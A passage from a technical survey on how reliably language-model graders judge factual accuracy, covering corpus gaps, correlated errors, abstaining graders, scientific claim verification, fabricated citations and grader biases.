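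| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90% | 80% |
| Supported | 63% | 72% |
| Contradicted | 5% | 10% |
| Not found | 32% | 18% |
| Score if "not found" counts as wrong | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Score if "not found" is dropped | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Counting "not found" as wrong puts B ahead by 9 points, although A is 10 points more accurate. In the earlier formula, a corpus gap is a false rejection, with r = 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B. Dividing each score by the model's corpus coverage would recover the true accuracies (0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90 and 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80). But to measure coverage, someone has to find out by other means which claims are true, separately for each model.

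Dropping the "not found" claims restores the order but makes both scores too high. With coverage c, and a share d of the false claims contradicted, the score becomes

pc / (pc + (1 − p)d).

This equals p only if c = d, which means the corpus settles true and false claims equally often. Usually it settles more of the true ones, because few people write articles refuting claims that a model has just made up. The models' ranking can also change. If the corpus contradicted only a fifth of B's false claims, B would score 0.95 and overtake A again.

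Together, the three shares set limits on a model's true accuracy without guesses about the missing claims. If the grader makes no mistakes and the corpus has no errors, true accuracy is at least the supported share and at most the supported and "not found" shares combined. That range is 63% to 95% for A and 72% to 90% for B. The ranges overlap, so this corpus cannot show which model is more accurate.

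Saeed and Razniewski define both kinds of score for LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, and their results show how much the choice can matter. On the subjects Wikipedia covers, the model's accuracy is 68.4% if "not found" counts as wrong and about 98% if it is dropped. In a pilot of 500 articles with the same settings, 89.5% of claims were supported, 4.5% contradicted and 6.0% unsettled, which gives scores of about 90% and 95%. From the pilot to the full encyclopedia, the lower score therefore falls by 21 points while the higher one rises by 3. The higher score also depends on the rare verdict "contradicted", which the grader seems to overuse. In a check of 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, a human annotator counted only 24 contradictions.

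Amatya and colleagues found that changing the corpus changed the ranking of real models. They first checked biographies from their retrained models against web search results, then rechecked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that gave long answers, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's new lead was statistically significant. The choice of corpus therefore affected whether these two training methods appeared to help.

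### Mistakes that models share

A grader that relies on its built-in knowledge was probably trained on many of the same web pages as the model it is testing. If a misconception is common on those pages, the model may repeat it and the grader may mark it correct.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A strong grader from another company may therefore still make the same mistakes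 as the model it grades.

Suppose the tested model answers 70% of questions correctly, the grader would answer 80% of them correctly, and the grader passes any answer that matches its own.

- If their errors are independent and random, the grader fails to recognize 20% of the correct answers and passes about 7% of the wrong ones. It reports an accuracy of 58%.
- If the grader is also wrong on half of the questions that the model gets wrong, and they then agree 60% of the time, it rejects only 7% of the correct answers but passes 30% of the wrong ones. It reports 74%.

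Shared errors have turned a score that was 12 points too low into one that is 4 points too high. Kim and colleagues saw a related pattern when they used one model's answers in place of the answer key. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed itself. They advise measuring error rates separately for each pair of model and grader.

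These results don't establish that shared training data is the cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of grader. It lists shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions and a reluctance to give top marks as possible causes, but its data could not separate them.

Using several graders helps mainly with mistakes that they make independently. If k graders have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

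k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to choosing between "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". The correlation was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of graders could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

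The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single grader (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, and asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and the "right" label was the one most of 100 people chose. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders.

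A panel can also share the bias of most of its graders. Of the seven graders in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), more were strict than lenient, and when the vote was close, the panel's mistakes tended to be false rejections.

### Letting the grader withhold a verdict

A grader does not have to judge every answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes SAGE, a procedure that searches the web only when the grader is unsure and gives no verdict if the grader remains unsure. It aims to keep the error rate among the verdicts it gives below a chosen target.

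The grader first judges the answer from built-in knowledge. If it assigns a probability a to the verdict "true", its uncertainty is

U = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a),

which is 0.69 when a is 50%, 0.33 when a is 90% and 0.06 when a is 99%. If U is at or below a threshold t₁, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the grader again. If the new uncertainty is at or below another threshold, t₂, the new verdict stands. If not, the grader abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

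To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues use a calibration set of answers already labelled correct or incorrect. For each pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts that would stand, m, and the mistakes among them, w. The observed error rate w/m could be low by luck, so they use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound instead. This is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing w or fewer mistakes in m verdicts. In terms of the beta distribution, it is

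BetaInv(0.95; w + 1, m − w).

If a grader makes 5 mistakes in 100 verdicts, the observed error rate is 5% and the upper bound is 10.2%, so these thresholds would narrowly miss a target of 10%. With 50 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound falls to 6.3%, so they would pass. A grader that makes no mistakes still needs 59 verdicts to get the bound below 5%. Among the pairs of thresholds that meet the target, the procedure picks the one that keeps the most verdicts.

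Badshah and colleagues tested four small graders, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from two models to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They repeatedly split the answers at random, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of dataset, model and grader. The table gives the share of answers that received a verdict when Qwen3-8B graded its own answers. The last column accounts for the search over thresholds.

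| Dataset | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target | 20%, built-in knowledge only | 20%, strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% | 59% | 93% |
| PopQA | 0% | 87% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 0% | 2% | 82% | 7% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% | 5% | 30% |

The second step greatly increased the number of verdicts, but only part of the gain came from the evidence. On HotpotQA, running that step with the search results left blank raised the share of answers that got a verdict from 5% to 57%, and including real results raised it to 74%. At a 5% target, which is closer to what a safety evaluation might want, this grader judged almost nothing outside TriviaQA. A stronger grader would probably do better.

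The last column matters because the 5% risk in the bound applies to thresholds fixed in advance. The procedure instead tries up to a million pairs of thresholds and keeps the most generous pair that passes, which may have passed by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a strict version, which divides the 5% among all the pairs. This restores the guarantee but reduces the share of NQ-Open answers with a verdict from 82% to 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same verdicts, but the larger shares in the table still come from thresholds without the full guarantee.

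The guarantee is also relative to the calibration labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a person, labeled the answers by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers, so any mistakes in the references or the matching carry over. The matching method alone can greatly change how many answers receive a verdict. With Qwen3-14B as the grader and a 15% target on NQ-Open, 56% of answers received a verdict when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did the matching, and none did when the labels required an exact match in wording.

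The thresholds apply only to data like the calibration set, so a new task, tested model or grader requires new labels and thresholds. Changes in search results mattered less. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the datasets about three months later, fewer than half of the pages in the combined old and new top-three lists appeared in both. The old thresholds still kept the average error rate below every target.

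Finally, the target limits the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections. If 80% of a model's answers are wrong, a grader that confidently rejects everything has an error rate of 20% and meets a 20% target, even though it rejects every correct answer. For a test of dangerous requests, a developer would need a separate limit on each kind of mistake. Leaving the grader's abstentions out of a model's score creates the same problem as dropping the "not found" claims, because the answers a grader can't judge may be right more or less often than the rest.

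## Tests on scientific literature

Answers are harder to check against research papers than against an encyclopedia, because papers often disagree with each other and an abstract may leave out the finding that would settle a claim. In most tests since 2020, graders have done well when given the right passage or an answer key, and much worse when relying on search results.

### From 5,000 abstracts to 500,000

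In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, an early test of checking claims against research papers. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as single claims, such as "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies". An expert reversed some of these to get claims that the papers contradict, which brought the total to 1,409. Other annotators then read the abstract of each cited paper and decided whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Two people independently labelled 232 claim-abstract pairs, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75. The annotators did not label claims true or false, because that would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

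Only 63% of the cited abstracts had enough evidence to support or refute the claim, even though another paper had cited the work for that claim. Much of the missing evidence was presumably in the full text, where a grader that reads only abstracts can't find it.

The test requires a system to find the relevant abstracts, pick out the sentences that matter and decide what they show. The team's system had an F1 of 74.7 when it was given the right abstracts and 47.4 when it had to find them among 5,183. Some of its other mistakes came from missing background knowledge. For example, the evidence on rapamycin mentions *Drosophila*, and the system had to know that this is a fruit fly.

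*Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (2021) describes a competition on SciFact in which 11 teams beat the previous best results by 60% and 44% on the two main measures. In *SciFact-Open* (2022), Wadden, Lo and colleagues kept 279 of the claims and enlarged the corpus to 500,000 abstracts. The table shows how this affected three of the leading systems. The second column gives the number of irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in each system's training data.

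| System | Irrelevant abstracts in training | Precision, small → large corpus | Recall, small → large | F1, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 64.0 → 25.0 | 73.0 → 67.2 | 68.2 → 36.4 |
| MultiVerS (10) | 10 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 73.0 → 53.0 | 67.6 → 51.3 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 40.7 | 72.5 → 52.4 |

VerT5erini, which was trained without irrelevant abstracts, returned a lot of unrelated material as evidence. MultiVerS, which was trained with many, stayed precise but missed most of the real evidence. The three systems had looked about equally good on the small corpus.

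Some of the drop may be due to the answer key. Nobody can read 140 million pairs of claims and abstracts, so annotators read only the 732 pairs that four systems had been most confident about, and the team treated all the others as irrelevant. Wadden and colleagues tested the effect by removing from the key the evidence each system had found, one system at a time. For three of the four systems, this lowered the system's own F1 by about 15%. A new system is therefore marked down for finding evidence that the annotators never read.

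The larger corpus also contained more evidence that was hard to classify. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and contradicting abstracts. In 91 of the 206 claim-abstract pairs that annotators examined, the abstract was broader or narrower than the claim or only closely related to it. For example, an abstract about survival in women with gynaecological cancer was counted as support for the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals.

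These systems are old, and even small language models now do fairly well on such claims without special training if they get the right document. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the five most relevant sentences from the source of each of 2,035 claims. The best, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on the three verdicts) of 0.79. The researchers expected better results if they accepted a verdict only when a second, more specialised model agreed, and otherwise answered "not found". This lowered all three models' scores, because the second model often rejected correct verdicts. The scores are hard to interpret in detail, since every contradicted claim came from SciFact and every unsettled one came from a different dataset, on clinical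 trials.

### Solar-cell questions with computed answers

In the solar-cell experiment by Han and colleagues, a program computed the answer key from device records, which avoided incomplete keys and disputed labels. The 755 questions come from seven types of template. Some require a single value from one paper, and others require a count, a median or a trend over several years. The program also scored the answers, with fixed tolerances such as 1% for a single value and 5% for a median.

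Six systems answered every question, producing the 4,530 answers. All six used Qwen3-14B to write answers of two to five sentences, and they differed only in what the model could consult. One gave it nothing, four used different kinds of search to find passages from papers, and the last added a database of the device records. Three graders then judged every answer under each of the conditions in the table. The true accuracy was 20.4%.

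| Grader | What it held | Cohen's kappa | False acceptance | False rejection | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved passages | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved passages | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
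| | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved passages | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

When given the key, Opus made almost no mistakes, but the small graders still made many. When given passages, both small graders agreed with the true verdicts less often (67.7% and 70.5%) than a grader that rejected every answer would have (79.6%).

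The type of question mattered too. On comparisons between materials and on trends, Opus's verdicts were close to chance without the key, with a kappa of at most 0.09, but its kappa was at least 0.90 with the key.

### Why the total looked right

With retrieved passages, Opus reported an accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure. Converting its error rates into numbers of answers shows why the two figures were so close.

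| | Truly correct | Truly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opus: correct | about 617 | about 321 |
| Opus: wrong | about 307 | about 3,285 |

Opus rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Because there were almost four times as many wrong answers as correct ones, each kind of mistake came to about 300 answers. The mistakes cancelled out in the total, as expected from the formula for the reported score at this accuracy. About a third of the answers that Opus passed were wrong.

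A developer who validated this grader by comparing totals would have concluded that it worked. Regrading 300 answers gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time, whatever material the grader had, so rerunning it to check that the results matched would not have exposed the mistakes either.

### Database answers and reversed rankings

The system with the database did best, with 52.6% of its answers correct, compared with 19.6% for the next best, which used keyword search. But the database system's mistakes were also the hardest to spot. Given only the question and answer, Opus accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 6–11% for the systems that searched only text. Opus also overestimated the database system's accuracy, at 66.4%. One likely reason is that a faulty database query still returns an exact and plausible number.

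In the condition with retrieved material, Opus could also read the queries and up to 50 rows of their results. It noticed, for instance, that one query had computed a mean instead of a median and that another had mixed lead-free tin cells with tin-lead cells. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 26.0%. The reported accuracy, 52.2%, was again almost exact, because Opus also rejected 24.2% of the correct answers. With the key, it accepted only 0.8% of the wrong answers.

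Many evaluations need only a ranking, which can survive a lot of mistakes if they affect all systems equally. Han and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

The six systems form 15 pairs. Opus ordered every pair correctly when given the key (τ = 1), got one wrong with passages (0.87) and got two wrong with neither (0.73). These results are less impressive than they seem because the best and worst systems were far apart and easy to rank. Without the key or passages, Qwen3-14B got seven pairs wrong (0.07) and Qwen3-8B got six wrong (0.20).

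Han and colleagues call this an inverted leaderboard. A τ near zero is closer to a random order, but one position was completely reversed. Both small graders put the system that had nothing to consult in first place, although it was right only 4.2% of the time and came last. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had written those answers from memory, so when it graded them with nothing to consult, it was checking them against the same memory. Qwen3-8B comes from the same family and may share many of the same errors.

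Some researchers still grade scientific answers this way. Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos (2026), in *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality*, compared six ways of searching 463,971 preprints. Their grader, Qwen2.5-32B, rated each answer's accuracy and faithfulness without seeing any of the retrieved papers, and its prompt didn't define either quality. The systems' average overall scores ran from 3.54 to 3.94 out of 5. The grader came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, which should help, but it could still judge an answer only by its wording. The study also measured how often a search found the paper that a question came from, which is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on the grader.

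### What the solar-cell experiment leaves open

Graders in the solar-cell experiment received the passages that the tested system had retrieved and did not run their own searches. If a system answered wrongly because it had found the wrong papers, the grader saw those same papers. For the system that consulted nothing, the grader had no passages at all. Many questions also required totals across far more papers than the passages covered. The poor results with passages therefore aren't evidence against a grader that searches independently for a single fact.

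A single 14-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers and got four out of five wrong, so Opus might make different mistakes on a stronger model's answers. Six of the 755 answers in the computed key rely on records with suspiciously high efficiencies, most of them probably from tests in dim indoor light, but leaving those questions out changed kappa by at most 0.005. Outsiders can't check much of this because the questions, answers and verdicts are not public.

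### When the search is independent

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, come closer to testing an independent search. Their software turned each of 1,752 health claims into a query for PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and reranked the abstracts it found. Several models then classified each claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled. The table gives the models' average macro-F1.

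| Evidence | Language models | Small classifiers trained on similar claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| PubMed search results | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Reference evidence from the datasets | 0.648 | 0.692 |

Giving the language models the right evidence nearly doubled their score. The evidence found by the search produced about 4% of that gain, and it made the classifiers worse. For claims with a known source paper, the software ranked that paper first 20.5% of the time and in the top ten 22.4% of the time, so reading ten results instead of one would hardly have helped. The searches failed mostly because of the query or because of what PubMed contains.

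More than half of the claims came from a collection built on fact-checking websites and health news, and PubMed is often the wrong place to check such claims. Retrieval helped with claims from collections that fit PubMed more closely, such as SciFact. Deka and Singh conclude that a system should search PubMed selectively. In a safety evaluation, this would mean choosing the corpus based on the kind of claim.

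Access to the papers can matter as much as the search method. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles that use the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. An earlier review had identified 102 such articles. The best tool, the coding agent Codex, found 42, and all five together found 57. After one of the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82, and another agent, Claude Code, found 79, up from 15.

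This was difficult partly because some databases don't index the full text. Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183. Some websites also refused automated requests, even for articles that anyone can read for free. A grader would fail less often than these tools, which had to find everything, because it needs only one good source to settle a claim. But when it finds no source, the relevant paper may just be behind a paywall.

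### Medical claims and expert labels

Some of the best evidence on how well AI models check a claim against an already chosen source comes from medicine. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare statements in AI answers with the web pages the answers cited. A statement counted as supported if any of the cited pages backed it. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average. However, the doctors were reviewing GPT-4's decisions instead of starting from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

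*MedProbeBench* (2026) reports a similar result, apparently without that problem, judging by its description. Three senior medical experts labelled 200 pairs of clinical claims and references. GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with the experts' majority label at a kappa of 0.79, about as high as the agreement between SciFact's annotators.

Agreement was much lower when experts had to weigh the evidence from several papers. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five clinical experts health claims from Reddit, each with ten abstracts of randomised trials found by a search. In the final round, which covered five claims, the kappa for agreement between their overall verdicts was 0.12.

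This figure makes the experts look more divided than they were. All of them gave the verdict "No Relevant Abstracts" on three of the five claims, and that verdict made up 20 of the 25 judgements overall. When one verdict is so common, kappa can be low even if people mostly agree. The experts differed on only two claims, too few to show how often doctors disagree about such evidence.

The more useful finding is probably the number of claims that trials couldn't settle, even with better retrieval. One post was about whether grapefruit interferes with epilepsy drugs, and no trial has tested the combination in question. Other trials would be unethical, such as ones that assign people to smoke. Several claims were also too vague to check. One person wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts couldn't agree on what that meant.

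A grader that finds several supporting papers may count the same evidence twice. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. In all ten attempts, the model correctly identified which of two other papers came from an independent trial. But when they added a second STRIVE paper and asked the model to assess the evidence as a whole, it marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

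The same thing happened with the two other treatments in the original test. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the truly independent trial. The evidence covers only a handful of cases, because repeating the same prompt shows only that the behaviour is stable. But the instruction is easy to add to any grader that uses the number of supporting papers to judge the strength of evidence.

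### Checking whether a cited paper exists

Bibliographic databases can also show whether the papers a model cites are real, often without using a language model as a grader. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked 1,147 PubMed identifiers in this way. Each identifier belongs to one paper, and a program can look it up in under ten seconds. A person needs an estimated two to five minutes to look up a reference that gives only an author and year.

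An identifier that works may still belong to the wrong paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics, so they checked titles as well as identifiers. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it from memory. Software then searched for each title the models gave in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and people reviewed every near match.

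Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the search couldn't find. Another 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier, and in 1.7% the model declined to answer. The remaining 7,581 references were verifiable, meaning the title and at least one identifier belonged to the same real paper. Only 48.3% of those were correct in every field.

| Field | Correct among verifiable references |
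|---|---|
| Journal | 97.1% |
| Year | 95.8% |
| Author list | 51.7% |
| All fields | 48.3% |

Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others. Which model looks better can therefore depend on how strict the check is. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references in 77.6% and 76.6% of their responses, but every field was correct in 54.6% of Opus's responses and only 19.9% of Sonnet's. Refusals also affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined more than half of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented.

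The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the models had no web access and the prompt asked for a complete reference. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabricated one from a published paper, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. A real paper would also count as invented if none of the four indexes listed it.

*Fabricated citations*, the same group's audit of the published literature, used this kind of check and reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. In a blind review of 500 entries, the software's precision was 91%. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 would be real references wrongly flagged. The review did not measure how many invented references the software missed.

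None of these checks shows whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it, and a retracted paper still has a working identifier. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tests whether a quotation appears in the cited paper. Its software compares the text directly, after correcting for the stray spaces and hyphens that PDF files introduce. Across eight models, it found between 70.0% and 84.5% of the quotations. Some of the rest may be genuine quotations garbled in the conversion from PDF.

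Scores for the same answers differed much less when a language model graded them, with averages for factual accuracy between 4.75 and 5.00 out of 5. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written the questions and the expected answers. It gave its own answers 5.00, although the software could not find 18% of the quotations in them.

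## Experiments on bias in the grader

When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own answers full marks in ResearchQA, it may have favoured its own writing, or the answers may have looked good enough to convince any grader. Experiments can separate such explanations by keeping an answer fixed, changing one thing and counting how many verdicts change. They show that graders sometimes trust false pages, overlook evidence in their own prompt and overrule the answer key, though the strongest recent models rarely overrule the key. The evidence on favouritism, length and tone is weaker because most of it comes from tests in which graders choose the better answer rather than judge which is true.

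### Changing one thing at a time

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), graders compared two answers, each labelled with a supposed type of author. The researchers then changed the labels but not the text. Graders favoured experts over other people, people over language models, and language models over unknown authors. They also favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, and on factual questions the date influenced them more than the author did.

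Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, sent 293 identical requests to a grader twice, with its randomness set to zero, and got a different verdict on 20 of them. A fair test has to subtract such changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore measure the effect of a cue as

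excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat.

If a fake citation changes 12% of verdicts and a plain repeat changes 7%, the excess is 5 percentage points. The excess counts as a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 points.

The change must also not affect the answer's accuracy. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people compared answers before and after a change of emotional tone and rated their factual consistency at 3.02 on a five-point scale, where 3 means no difference. A grader that gave the second version a lower accuracy score was therefore reacting to the tone.

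### Grading against a false answer key

*Judging Against the Reference*, from January 2026, replaced the answers in the answer key with false ones. It used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the dataset, so that the University of California had 126 campuses instead of 10. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer, such as Iceland being made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

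GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the true answer and another giving the false one. With two keys and two answers, each question had four pairings. The graders had to judge by the key, so the right verdict was "correct" whenever the answer matched the key, even if both were false. The study's main measure is

accuracy gap = accuracy with true keys − accuracy with false keys.

With true keys, all thirteen graders were at least 92% accurate in the random-swap test. The table gives their accuracy with false keys.

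| Grader | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 44.2% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.9% | 56.5% | 85.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.2% | 36.2% | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.3% | 57.2% | 83.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.4% | 45.7% | 87.5% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 69.8% | 35.1% | 90.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 74.5% | 54.7% | 86.7% | 75.7% |
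| Qwen-3-30B | 69.7% | 49.3% | 86.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.8% | 70.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 83.5% | 58.3% | 95.9% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 91.5% | 85.2% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.7% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 95.1% |

On science questions, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen-3-30B from 98.6% to 49.3%. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which works through a problem before answering, fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%.

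The researchers conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable. The results for ordinary models are consistent with this, and the largest Qwen-2.5 did worst of its family on science questions. The last three rows fit the conclusion poorly. The larger reasoning version of Qwen-3 was 27 points more accurate than the smaller one on science questions, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. One pair of sizes can't establish a rule, but these figures don't support calling the problem a fundamental limitation of language-model graders.

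The four pairings show that the graders failed in different ways. The next table gives the share of answers each one passed on science questions with random swaps. (The paper's breakdown differs from its averages by a point or two in places.)

| Grader | True key, true answer | True key, false answer | False key, true answer | False key, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of the key | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
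| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 2.4% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99.9% | 2.6% | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 99.9% | 3.3% | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 100.0% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 4.8% | 8.2% | 98.8% |

When given a false answer key, GPT-4o rejected nearly all answers, including 86% of those that matched the key. The small reasoning model accepted nearly all answers, as if an answer only had to match either the key or the model's built-in knowledge.

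Whether a grader should ignore a false answer key depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to find out what is true, a grader that overrules the key prevents an error. But a developer may supply a key because a fact has changed since the grader was trained, or because specialists know the subject better than the grader does. A grader that overrules such a key brings back the mistake the key was meant to prevent.

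When the key is false, a verdict that is right for one of these aims is wrong for the other, so a grader's accuracy about the truth is 100% minus its figure in the first table. On science questions, that accuracy is 63.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for GPT-5. GPT-4o often departed from the key, but its verdicts were right only about half the time for either aim. GPT-5 applied keys best, so it would also reproduce almost every error in them.

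Real errors in answer keys probably look more like the plausible swaps, which lowered scores less. With these swaps, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on science questions, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3 points on any dataset.

The gap seems to come from a conflict between the false key and the grader's built-in knowledge. When the researchers used a grader's own wrong answer as the false key, the gap almost vanished, so the graders were able to follow the instructions. The gap was larger when the false key named someone famous and smaller for fast-changing facts, where built-in knowledge is presumably weaker.

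The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy gap on science questions, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| "Use only the key" | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

With random swaps, only the direct instruction clearly narrowed the gap on all four datasets, by 9 to 15 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse on the science questions. In all 50 cases the researchers read where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, the grader had used its own knowledge to contradict the answer key. Changing the model worked far better. Replacing Qwen-3-30B with its reasoning version cut the gap from 49.3 to 13.8 points.

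### Trusting a false page

A grader that searches for evidence can make the opposite mistake and accept whatever it finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested this by removing or altering the evidence for claims with known labels. With the original English evidence, a Llama model classified 80% of the claims correctly. Removing some of the most relevant evidence lowered its accuracy to 56%, altering the evidence subtly lowered it to 22%, and altering it more heavily lowered it to 17%. The percentages suggest that the test used only about 95 claims, but the difference between missing and false evidence is too large for chance to explain.

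Fabricated evidence can also mislead stronger models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false claims from 1 to 5. For claims that distorted a real news story only slightly, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91 after it saw fabricated supporting evidence. For blatant falsehoods, it rose from 1.19 to 2.86. These results partly reflect the difficulty of the test, since human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. The models also had no genuine pages to compare it with, whereas a grader with web access usually would.

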